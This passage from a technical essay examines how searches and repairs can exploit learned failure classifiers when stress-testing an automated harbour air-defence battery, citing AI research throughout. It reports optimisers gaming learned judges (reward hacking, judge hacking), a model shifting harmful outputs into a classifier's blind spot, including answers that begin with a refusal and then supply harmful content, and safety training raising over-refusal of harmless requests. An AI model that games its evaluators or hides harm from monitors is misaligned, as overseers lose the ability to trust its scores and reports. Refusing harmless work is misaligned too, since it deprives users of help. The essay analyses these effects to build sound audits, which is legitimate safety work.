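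Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then used them to pick the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new questions. Each proxy's highest gold score rose in line with √(ln *M*), which explained 97% to 99% of the variation with noise-free labels and about 95% or 96% with noisy ones. For the smallest proxy, plain ln *M* fitted almost as well. They leave tests with human preferences to future work.

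These numbers come from text comparisons, so applying them to engagements is an analogy. The theory treats every candidate as an independent draw, but two engagements that differ only by one second of launch time are nearly identical. A tree search doesn't draw independent candidates either, so the best-of-*N* formula can't convert the search's effort into *K*. The theory also assumes that nobody uses earlier results to choose which pairs to label, so a panel that labels what the search finds might do better than the bound. The order of magnitude probably does carry over. A few thousand labels aren't enough to justify accepting the top result of a million engagements without checking it.

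### More accurate judges

A more accurate model should be harder to exploit, and Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, measured how much harder. The October 2026 study used reinforcement learning to train small language models to solve school mathematics problems. A second model, the judge, set the reward by deciding whether each answer was correct without seeing the correct answer. In adaptive stress testing, the solver can also be a reinforcement learner, and a failure classifier would be its judge.

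Accuracy on new problems rose by no more than about 4 percentage points in any of the 12 pairings of learner and judge, and it fell under the weaker judges. With the smallest Qwen2.5 judge, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 68% to 100%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 9%. The wrong answers were fluent. One correctly set out a sum as 5 + 8 + 28 but gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and a strong judge accepted it.

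The table shows five of the judges, all paired with the same learner. The accuracy measure is the chance that the judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. At the start, Wang set each judge's threshold to accept 80% of correct answers.

| Judge | Accuracy before training | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted late in training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
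| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 0.89 | 16% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0.84 | 27% | 86% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.84 | 28% | 76% |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 0.83 | 27% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.74 | 45% | 99% |

More accurate judges were exploited less, with a rank correlation of −0.69 between accuracy and depth of exploitation across all 12 pairings. But even the best judge ended up accepting almost half of the wrong answers. Accepting a wrong answer corresponds to a false alarm by the earlier harbour classifier, so that classifier's 2% false-alarm rate could rise just as steeply during a search. These were small models on one task, and a stronger judge would presumably do better.

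The team also has to measure the accuracy on fresh cases. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a language model that graded code from 1 to 5. After its developers tuned its instructions on 15 codebases, its grades exactly matched the reference grades on 80% of them. With the same instructions, its grades matched on 51.9% of the full set of 54. If the 15 were part of the 54, the figure for the other 39 was about 41%. Some of this drop may come from the reference grades, because senior engineers graded only 15 of the codebases and a model calibrated to their grades graded the rest.

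Bugs outside the judge can also make the score wrong. In an earlier version of the same project, an optimiser that rewrote the judge's instructions replaced the grading guide with a placeholder. The judge stopped giving grades, and the program that read its output filled in a 3 for each missing grade. The human grades happened to be close to 3, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the optimiser kept the empty guide. A search of the harbour would find similar bugs. If the simulator occasionally crashes and the logging code records a crashed run as a 1, crashes will fill the top of the list.

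### What a failure search needs

The evidence so far suggests that a search will exploit a learned *E*. But a test team needs only some real failures and can have people check each case the search finds before anyone acts on it, whereas a developer optimising a language model wants the best possible answer and releases the model that produces it.

The difference is large even in the earlier example with normal errors. Suppose the panel calls an engagement a failure if its true part is at least 3, which happens in one random trace in 740.

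| Score | Chance of a real failure, ordinary errors only | Chance of a real failure, with the rare large errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 8% | 8% |
| 6 | 50% | 26% |
| 8 | 92% | 0.3% |

At a score of 4, half of the score is error, yet one trace in 13 is a failure, so the search finds failures nearly 60 times as often as random testing. When the score has rare large errors, traces that score 6 are less bad on average than traces that score 4, but they are more than three times as likely to be failures. The average matters to someone who has to accept the top-scoring trace, but a panel can discard false alarms. Based on the table, an easy precaution would be to draw the panel's shortlist from several score ranges instead of only from the top.

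False alarms then mainly waste review time. If the panel watches 30 traces a day and a quarter are failures, it will find about 75 failures in ten days, which is plenty for the engineers to work on.

More seriously, false alarms can crowd out real failures. Corso and colleagues complained that adaptive stress testing tends to rediscover the same types of failure, even with a written *E*. If a classifier wrongly gives high failure scores to, say, traces with moored ferries, 290 of the 300 traces on the shortlist may be versions of that one mistake. A calculation that treats the flagged traces as independent would miss this. If one in five flagged traces is a real failure, it would give any ten of them an 89% chance of including at least one, even when all ten repeat the same mistake and include none.

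Software companies handle this by looking for patterns among the false alarms. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (2026) describes engineers who reviewed 600 possible bugs flagged by automatically generated tests, checked each other's assessments, and used what they learned to refine filtering rules. *Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures* (2023) describes a way to automate part of this by learning readable rules for failures that arise only because the test conditions were invalid or unrealistic. A harbour team could group similar traces, show the panel one or two from each group, and set aside any group the panel rejects. It should still show the panel an occasional trace from the rejected groups, since a real failure may resemble a false alarm.

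### When nobody reviews the finds

The reply holds only if someone reviews the cases that the search flags. If the learned score alone determines which engagements count as failures, the results include every false alarm as a failure, and a longer search adds more of them.

Research on attacks against language models shows how a search can exploit a learned failure score. These attacks search for prompts that cause a model to produce harmful text, and another model usually decides whether they succeeded. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked such decisions against 6,642 human labels. The automatic judges had agreed well with people in earlier tests, but they did little better than chance on outputs from attacks, and many reported successes were false alarms. One popular attack tries up to 10,000 variations of a prompt and counts a success if the judge flags any of the outputs. In one comparison,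 it had the highest reported success rate of the attacks tested, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms.

A navy that compared two batteries by counting flagged engagements could also rank them in the wrong order, because a battery would look worse the less the classifier suited its style of engagement.

The paper recommends collecting several flagged outputs for each case instead of stopping at the first, and multiplying the success rate by the share of flags that people confirm. Both would work for weapons, but the second requires a panel to review a sample of the flags. Wahi concludes that a learned judge should advise, and that its approval should never override a fixed rule. For the harbour, this supports using the classifier as a guide, as well as the earlier proposal that no learned score may overrule a written prohibition.

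Even a careful review can correct only the score's false alarms, because the panel never sees the failures that score low.

### Penalising unlikely engagements

Adaptive stress testing partly protects a learned failure score from being exploited, because its penalty for improbable disturbances keeps the search near ordinary traffic, where the classifier has seen more examples. Du and Driggs-Campbell dropped the likelihood term that imposes this penalty, so their search lacks that protection.

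The penalty removes unusual false alarms but ranks common ones higher. The table shows the reward suggested earlier, log *p* + *βμ* with *β* = 2, for three invented one-step engagements.

| Engagement | Probability | Classifier's score | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interception near an empty, moored ferry (false alarm) | 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.2 |
| Wreckage falls on a crowded deck (real failure) | 0.001 | 0.95 | −5.0 |
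| The radar draws one ferry as five (false alarm) | 0.00001 | 0.99 | −9.5 |

The strange radar picture now ranks below the real failure, as it should. The moored ferry still ranks first, so the panel has to find and correct false alarms of that kind.

Developers of language models use a similar penalty on divergence from the original model. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, it had the same effect on the gold score as stopping the optimisation sooner, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings. Kwa and colleagues prove that a divergence penalty can fail completely when errors in the score are heavy-tailed. An optimiser can raise the average score while barely changing its behaviour, by very rarely producing an output whose score is far too high. They note that a bounded score prevents this. The harbour team should therefore use the classifier's 0-to-1 score in the reward,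 not the log-odds.

### Stopping early

If the true quality of the finds rises and then falls, the best place to stop is the peak, but it is hard to locate. The curve fitted by Gao and colleagues peaks at *d* = *α*/2*β*, but they could calculate *α* and *β* only because they had the gold scores. The rule from Aouad and colleagues needs *p*, which nobody knows for a harbour, and different guesses for *p* give stopping points from 110 to 11,000 candidates. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue more generally in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate in advance the point where optimisation turns harmful.

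Their concern is general-purpose AI that might resist correction once training has gone too far. A test team can recover more easily, because it can save every trace, have the panel review a few at regular intervals, and go back to the earlier finds if the share of real failures drops. Searching too long then wastes some computing time and a day or two of the panel's work. Stopping early could miss the rarest failures, which may turn up only in a long search.

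### Several classifiers instead of one

The team could train several classifiers and average their scores, hoping their errors cancel out. In the example with normal errors, averaging four classifiers with independent errors cuts the error variance to a quarter and raises the expected true part of a score of 4 from 2 to 3.2. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the expected true part rises only to about 2.5, and adding more classifiers cannot raise it above 2.7.

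Errors are usually correlated across models. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that groups of reward models reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it, because all the members shared some mistakes. Groups whose members differed from the start of training did better than those whose members differed only in the final stage. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) likewise finds that members share mistakes, but reports that cautious ways of combining their scores help most when the labels are noisy. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, judges from different developers were sometimes almost unanimous but wrong.

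Classifiers trained on one panel's labels can share errors because they share the gaps in those labels. If no labelled trace contains a moored ferry, every classifier has to extrapolate to traces that do, and their errors may well be similar. Training each classifier on a different part of the labels would make them more varied, but each would have fewer labels to learn from.

A cautious rule, such as taking the lowest score in the group, removes false alarms because one low score is enough to reject a find. For the same reason, the search also drops any real failure that a single member scores too low. Where the panel reviews everything anyway, averaging the scores is probably the better choice.

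### Relabelling the finds

The most direct remedy is to have the panel label what the search finds, retrain the classifier and search again. Robotics researchers have done this for years, because robots that learn from a success classifier often find states that the classifier mistakes for success. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019) notes that preventing this in advance would require negative examples from every part of the state space. In its method, a person labels a modest number of the states that the robot reaches.

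Other robotics teams use shortcuts, and not all of them suit a weapon:

- *SERL* (2024) describes a method that adds every state the robot visits to the training data as a negative example, with no human check. A navy that copied this would label every find "acceptable", including the real failures, and so teach the classifier to ignore them.
- In *PAKT* (2026), a team collected about 3,000 negative and 1,500 positive images for each task before training, deliberately including near misses such as a part only halfway into its slot. They then left the classifier unchanged. For the harbour, near misses would be alarming engagements that the panel accepts, such as a hit close to an empty barge.
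- *RecoveryChaining* (2024) retrains its classifiers continually and lets them stand in for a full simulation only while at least 95% of their positive predictions are correct. This is a sensible condition for using a learned score as a verdict. The earlier harbour classifier, with about 4% of its flags correct on ordinary engagements, would be nowhere near it.

Repeated relabelling has diminishing returns. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting the same amount of optimisation into *k* rounds, with a new reward model each time, improves the final gold score by an amount proportional to ln *k*. Going from one round to two would help as much as going from two to four. They derived this from their fitted curves and didn't test it. By the same calculation, relabelling doesn't reduce the ordinary noise that accounted for half the score in the first example.

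Retraining can also fail less visibly. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the risk that an evaluator and the system optimised against it may adapt to each other and develop shared blind spots. In a failure search, the panel labels only the traces the search finds, so each round of retraining helps correct the classifier's false alarms but does little to correct its low scores for real failures. This is another reason to have the panel label some traces that the search didn't choose.

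### The missing experiment

A navy could find out how far its search exploits its classifier by plotting the failures the panel confirms against the amount of searching. Nobody appears to have published such a curve for a weapon.

The closest evidence is in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, which followed several attacks as they progressed. People judged outputs from late in an attack to be no more harmful than earlier ones, and the automatic judges' scores didn't rise consistently either. People labelled only outputs that an automatic judge had already flagged, so the result is little guide to failures the judge missed.

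For the harbour, the team would freeze the classifier and save the highest-scoring traces after 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 simulated engagements. A second panel, which had supplied no training labels, would review these traces blind, mixed with ordinary ones. For each stage, the team would plot the average learned score, the share of traces the panel called failures, and the number of different kinds of failure among them. The baseline would be a random search with the same number of engagements.

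If the confirmed share rises with the score, the search isn't exploiting the classifier much, at least up to that point. If the score rises while the share stays level, the extra searching is mostly finding the classifier's errors. A falling share would be overoptimization in the sense of Gao and colleagues. The search could also find fewer kinds of failure even while the share rises, if it kept returning the same real weakness.

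The experiment is feasible. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the confirmed share from 20% to 10%, the panel would need to review about 200 traces at each stage, or 800 in all. At 30 traces a day, this would take 27 working days, plus time for the ordinary traces and the baseline. Reviewing 50 traces at each stage would take only a week, but the margin of error on a share of 20% would be about 11 percentage points either way, enough to hide the fall.

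The resulting curve would apply only to that classifier and search method. A better search method would find the classifier's errors sooner, so the team would have to repeat at least part of the review whenever it changed either one.

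## Missed failures when the weapon is improved against the learned test

A search for failures picks out engagements with high scores on the learned test, and the panel reviews them and can discard false alarms. During repair, developers change the software until the engagements that failed no longer score as failures, then test again and repeat. An engagement can score low because the battery behaved well or because the test is wrong about it. The panel does not watch engagements that pass, so it cannot catch the failures that the test misses.

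### Zero measured failures

Suppose the battery fails in 200 of 10,000 test engagements, a true failure rate of 2%. The learned test catches 180 of these failures and misses 20. If the engineers fix those 180 without causing new failures, the true failure rate falls to 0.2%, but the measured rate falls to zero because the test misses all 20 that remain.

The battery now fails a tenth as often, which is a good result, but the measured failure rate of zero is still wrong. The 90% detection rate no longer holds either, because the same test now detects none of the battery's failures. A navy that tried to correct for missed failures by dividing the measured rate by 0.9 would still get zero.

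Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, derive the same result for a cheap language model that learns from the answers a stronger model rejects. If the corrections affect only errors that the checker can see,

final error ≈ initial error × share of errors that the checker misses.

For the battery, this is 2% × 0.1 = 0.2%. The result can be better if a correction also fixes errors that the checker doesn't detect. An engineer who finds that the battery ignores any vessel without a transponder will probably fix this for fishing boats as well as ferries. In a simulated version of the loop, the formula predicted a final error of 33%, and the actual error was 25%. The checker's estimate stayed near 5% throughout.

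With real language models, the retraining made the cheap model worse. The true error rate of the answers it delivered ranged from 14% to 32%, but the checker's estimate stayed at about 3%. This was a single training run, and the retraining method alone seems to have caused the damage.

Rajput and colleagues also found that the share of errors a checker misses depends on the model being tested. One checker accepted 12% of the wrong answers from a very small model but 55% of those from a model 28 times larger, whose mistakes were more convincing. If the same holds for weapons, a detection rate measured on early versions of the battery's software will overstate the share of failures the test catches in the finished version, because the remaining failures will be subtler.

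### Repairs that move the failures

The calculation above assumes that repairs cause no new failures. Suppose the engineers stop the battery from firing above ferries by making it wait. In some engagements, the wreckage then lands among small open boats fishing beside the channel. The classifier's training data included few such boats, and it usually passes these engagements. They form a blind spot, a group of situations where missed failures cluster.

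The repair changes the timing of every engagement, including those in which the battery used to perform well. If wreckage now falls on open boats in 250 of those, the totals are as follows.

| 10,000 engagements | Failures caught | Failures missed | True rate | Measured rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before repair | 180 | 20 | 2% | 1.8% |
| After a clean repair | 0 | 20 | 0.2% | 0% |
| After a repair that moves wreckage onto open boats | 0 | 270 | 2.7% | 0% |

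The contractor would send the navy the same test report for either repair.

An engineer who watches the new engagements may notice the fishing boats, but an automatic repair program has only the score. *AutoRepair* (2023), for example, describes retraining neural-network controllers after tests find unsafe runs, and reports that the safety rate rose by 0.4% to 14.2% on test sets. *A Bayesian approach to breaking things* (2023) describes a framework that predicts and repairs failures, such as lost connections in a drone swarm. A repair program can exploit a learned judgment of recklessness much more easily than a test for lost connections, because a lost connection is easy to define.

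Simulated control tasks provide some direct evidence that optimisation favours actions whose learned danger estimate is too low. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) studies programs that learn to earn rewards while keeping a cost, such as damage, below a limit. The program estimates the future cost of each action and picks actions partly to lower that estimate. If two launch times both have a true cost of 10, and the program estimates them at 8 and 12, it will choose the one estimated at 8, which understates the true cost by a fifth.

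The researchers compared the estimated costs with true costs averaged over 1,000 simulated episodes. The estimates were consistently too low during training under two different methods. The simulator defined these costs exactly, so a model of human judgment would have further errors that training could exploit.

Their remedy stores unsafe states that the program has already visited and raises the estimated cost of anything similar. A weapon team could similarly keep every failure the panel has confirmed and rerun it on each new version. This would catch old failures that come back, but not the ones over the fishing boats, which the panel has never seen.

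### The share and the amount of hidden harm

The closest measurement of what happens in a blind spot during repeated improvement comes from language models. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to stop helping with harmful requests. (They are not the group that developed adaptive stress testing.) The reward came from a learned safety classifier. Most runs used a commercial one called Jev, which returns the probability *p* that a response is harmful. In the main version the reward was 1 − *p*, and each run produced 76,800 responses.

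Jev confidently passes a response when *p* is below about 0.07. A harmful response that it confidently passes is a "confident miss", the equivalent of a missed failure. To find these misses, the researchers had two other models label the responses, and kept those labels out of the reward. They then tracked two quantities among the responses to harmful requests:

share = confident misses / harmful responses

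amount = confident misses / all responses.

In the harbour table, both repairs raise the share of failures that the learned test misses from 10% to 100%, because the only failures left are ones it misses. The amount of missed failures stays at 0.2% after the clean repair but rises to 2.7% after the bad one, so the share alone can't distinguish the two repairs.

In all 11 runs that used Jev's probability as the reward, the main reference model found that the amount of confidently passed harm fell, and the decrease was statistically significant in seven. Its share of all harm rose in nine. In a typical run, harmful responses fell from 10.3% to 3.0% of all responses. Confidently passed harm fell from 1.48% to 0.54%, so its share of all harm grew from 14% to 18%. Training reduced both the harm that Jev could detect and the harm it couldn't, but the detectable harm fell faster. The second reference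 model found a decrease in confidently passed harm in ten of the 11 runs.

This is fairly encouraging, since reinforcement learning exploits a score much more aggressively than an engineer fixing faults by hand does. But the language models could easily pass by refusing. In the runs that people later audited, about 95% of the responses that both Jev and the main reference model passed were refusals. Refusing a harmful request is harmless whether or not the classifier has blind spots. The battery has no such option, because if it never fires it loses the base, and if it fires later the wreckage lands somewhere else.

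Even for the language models, the solution had a drawback. One of them, Qwen, refused 18% of a set of difficult but harmless requests before training and 48% or 77% afterwards, depending on the run. A team that improves a weapon against a failure test therefore has to track mission success too.

### Yes-or-no scores

Lee and colleagues also tried a reward with only two values, 1 if *p* was below 0.5 and 0 otherwise, using the same classifier. In the two runs, both on the Llama model, confidently passed harm rose from 2.4% to 3.9% and from 2.0% to 3.7%. Both increases were significant and met their criterion for "escape", meaning that the model was moving more harm into the blind spot.

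The usual measures did not show this. The total share of harmful responses fell in both runs, and the attack success rate on a standard benchmark fell from 29% to about 16%. A team that checked only those figures would have approved the training.

Two runs on one small model are limited evidence, and the researchers didn't try the yes-or-no reward on Qwen, but they did find a plausible mechanism. The training method compares eight responses to the same request, and the model learns nothing from the group if all eight earn the same reward. This happened in 92% of groups with the yes-or-no reward, compared with 70–75% when the reward was the probability. The remaining yes-or-no groups had a disproportionate effect because the differences between their rewards were much larger.

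Reducing a failure score to pass or fail discards similar information. With a threshold of 0.5, a repair that lowers an engagement's score from 0.95 to 0.55 appears to achieve nothing, while one that lowers it from 0.51 to 0.49 appears to fix the problem. A contractor paid for each engagement that passes would have no financial reason to lower the score further.

It is better to repair against the graded score, such as robustness for a temporal-logic rule, and use the threshold only to select traces for review. The panel should also review engagements that a repair has moved from just above the threshold to just below it.

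A graded score isn't enough by itself. When Lee and colleagues replaced Jev with an open classifier called WildGuard, still using probabilities, the amount of hidden harm showed no real change under their first reference model but rose in both runs under their second. The rise was significant in one run, from 0.95% to 2.01%. Most of the responses behind the rise began with a refusal and then supplied what the user had asked for. The first reference model labelled only 18 of 310 such responses unsafe, so a team relying on it would have missed the rise.

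### A second learned test is weak insurance

A navy might try to catch the missed failures with a second classifier. If that classifier also detected 90% of failures and its errors were independent of the first one's, it would catch all but two of the 20 failures that remain after the clean repair.

Real classifiers share far more of their errors. In a set of human-labelled responses, Jev confidently missed 30 of the 267 harmful ones. Lee and colleagues ran two other safety classifiers on the same responses, each set to refer as many uncertain cases to another judge as Jev did. One missed 15 of Jev's 30 and the other missed 16. If the errors had been independent, each would have missed about three. With an overlap of about half, a second test in the harbour would leave about ten of the 20 missed failures instead of two.

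Larger models don't solve this. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had language models grade the cases on which Jev was most confidently wrong. The models repeated its error 96% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if their verdicts were independent of Jev's. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested three leading models from different developers, each more than 90% accurate. All three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the more accurate models are, the more their errors coincide.

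The problem is older than language models. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. In their 1986 experiment, 27 people each wrote a program to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor, and the programs failed together much more often than they would have by chance.

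Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million random inputs, compared with about 115 expected by chance. Many programs made the same geometrical mistake when implementing a difficult part of the specification, and ambiguous wording caused other shared failures. Two classifiers trained to recognise excessive harm share a far more ambiguous specification.

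A second test is still worth having. Taking a majority vote among three of the 48 programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Varying the tests also helps. Hossain and colleagues got about twice as much independent information from a mixture of strong and weak judges as from the strong ones alone.

For the harbour, a different kind of test, such as a count of the people within 100 metres of falling wreckage, would probably add more than a second classifier trained on the same labels. A high count would be a reason to show the engagement to the panel even if the classifier had passed it, but would not by itself make the engagement a failure.

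### People reviewing the passes

Two people also labelled 200 responses from late in Jev's training runs, and they judged ten that Jev had confidently passed to be harmful. In other runs, Lee and colleagues used a language model as a second judge for cases in which Jev was uncertain. That model caught none of the ten. Two much stronger models each caught the same one. If the harbour's missed failures were as hard for a second test to catch as these ten were for the stronger models, the second test would miss 18 of the 20.

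The ten cases are less clear-cut than they sound. The annotators agreed only slightly better than chance, and they never both called the same confident miss harmful. One annotator's answer usually settled disagreements. The shared blind spot may therefore be in cases where people disagree, as the invented panel did over the ferry. A review by two officers would be a poor way to measure missed failures of this kind.

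The audit also showed that the reference models overstated the problem. Of the responses that Jev passed and the main reference model flagged, people judged only 13% harmful. The researchers estimated that the reference models had overstated confident misses seven- to ninefold. A navy that used a second classifier to count missed failures could count far too many or far too few.

### An audit for engagements

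Lee and colleagues turned their checks into a protocol for classifiers used as rewards. Its stages can be adapted to a weapon, with a panel replacing the reference models wherever time allows.

1. **Check the direction of the errors before repairs begin.** The team freezes the classifier and its threshold, then compares its output with the panel's labels on a set of traces that contains many failures. Jev's confident errors were all misses, with no false alarms. If the harbour classifier's misses mostly involve open boats, the team knows where repairs are likely to push the battery's behaviour.
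2. **Track the failures that pass during development.** For each major software version, the panel reviews a sample of passed traces, and the team estimates both the share and the amount of missed failures. If the amount clearly falls, development continues. If it clearly rises, the team stops and changes the test. If the sample can't settle the question, the panel reviews more.
3. **Have experts review passed traces from the finished version.** They should review the traces blind, with some flagged ones mixed in. If they find failures, the engineers repair them and the next review uses fresh traces, since passing a trace the engineers have just worked on proves little.
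4. **Repeat the checks after any change of model, weapon or rules of engagement.** A minor update to the classifier may need only the first two steps. A new classifier needs all of them.

The protocol's offline checks can be very cheap to repeat. Rescoring 4,324 responses with a new version of Jev cost 14 cents, and the two versions agreed on at least 98% of them. An update can leave a blind spot almost unchanged, as the new version confidently missed 29 harmful responses and the old one had missed 30.

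Changes to the weapon or its surroundings need more attention. In *Blind to What They Can Fix*, Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) had AI agents write programs for games and office tasks, along with checks meant to detect when a program's assumptions no longer held. The programs scored well at first, but when the researchers changed the environment, the checks missed 52% to 89% of the resulting failures in four of the five domains. OpenAI's coding agent Codex could repair at least 90% of the failures its checks had missed once someone called it back.

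A simple rule, which raised an alarm when a program's success count fell below half its usual level, missed less than 10% of the failures in three of those domains. The agents also wrote much better checks when they knew what the checks were for. After Cao and colleagues told Codex that its checks were the only thing that would call it back, the share of failures missed in one game fell from 69% to 6%. A contractor writing tests for a navy should likewise know which decisions depend on those tests.

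The labels depend on the rules of engagement. If a navy tightens its rules, some engagements that the panel accepted last year become failures, but the classifier will still pass them. Such changes are not rare. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in September 2024 and again in April 2026, when it added material on reducing civilian harm, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. After such a revision, the panel should relabel a sample of old traces, especially those close to the previous threshold.

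Retesting can build on earlier tests. *Transfer Learning for Efficient Iterative Safety Validation* (2020) found that a search for failures in driving and grid simulations worked better when it reused what earlier searches had learned about related versions. This saves computing time but starts the search near the old failures, so some of the time saved should go to searching elsewhere.

### What 300 clean traces show

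The bound given earlier for a learned formula also applies to a review of passed traces. If the panel watches 300 randomly chosen passed traces and finds no failures, the navy can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of passed traces are failures. At 30 traces a day, the review takes ten days.

A sample of 300 random passes is enough to distinguish the two repairs in the earlier table. If 2.7% of passes are missed failures, the chance that the sample contains none is about 1 in 4,000, so the panel would almost certainly discover the wreckage among the fishing boats. With the clean repair's rate of 0.2%, the panel would find no missed failures 55% of the time. Confirming a rate as low as 0.2% would take about 1,500 traces with no failures among them, or 50 days.

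The calculation assumes that the panel recognises every failure it watches. If it recognises only 80%, the bound rises from 1% to about 1.25%.

The panel could not feasibly confirm much lower rates. Showing that fewer than one engagement in a million is a missed failure would take about 3 million clean traces, which the panel would need more than 270 years to review. Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion about life-critical software in general in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They also rejected multiplying the failure rates of separately written programs as a shortcut, because nobody can establish that the programs fail independently.

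Random review is also a slow way to correct a test, though it is a sound way to measure one. In Rajput and colleagues' simulated loop, checking 40% of all items at random and training on the results lowered the final error only from 25% to 22%. Most of the checks fell on items the automatic checker already handled correctly. Using four checkers lowered the error to 14%, but the researchers had made the checkers' blind spots independent, which those of real classifiers are not.

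### An enemy who chooses the situation

The 1% bound is an average over the engagements the navy sampled. In the clean-repair case, suppose small open boats are under the drone in 0.4% of ordinary engagements and the battery fails in half of those. The overall rate is then 0.4% × 50% = 0.2%, well within the bound.

An enemy who notices this after a few interceptions can send every drone over the fishing fleet. Open boats will then be under the drone in every engagement instead of 0.4% of them, and the battery will fail half the time. The battery hasn't changed, and the audit was correct for the traffic it covered. The enemy may welcome pictures of the navy dropping wreckage on fishermen, and doesn't need to know that a learned test exists.

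A larger random sample would be an inefficient fix for this, because only about one of 300 random traces would involve an open boat. If the team instead set up ten engagements over open boats, the chance of seeing no failure would be about 1 in 1,000.

With the same 300 reviews, the panel could watch ten traces from each of 30 situations. Officers playing the enemy should choose many of the situations and control the drones' routes and timing, and the panel should watch the results regardless of the classifier's score. Ten clean traces rule out only a failure rate above about 26% in that situation, so this first pass is useful for finding large blind spots. To claim a rate below 1%, the team would need about 300 clean traces for each situation, and it would have no estimate for situations nobody thought to include.
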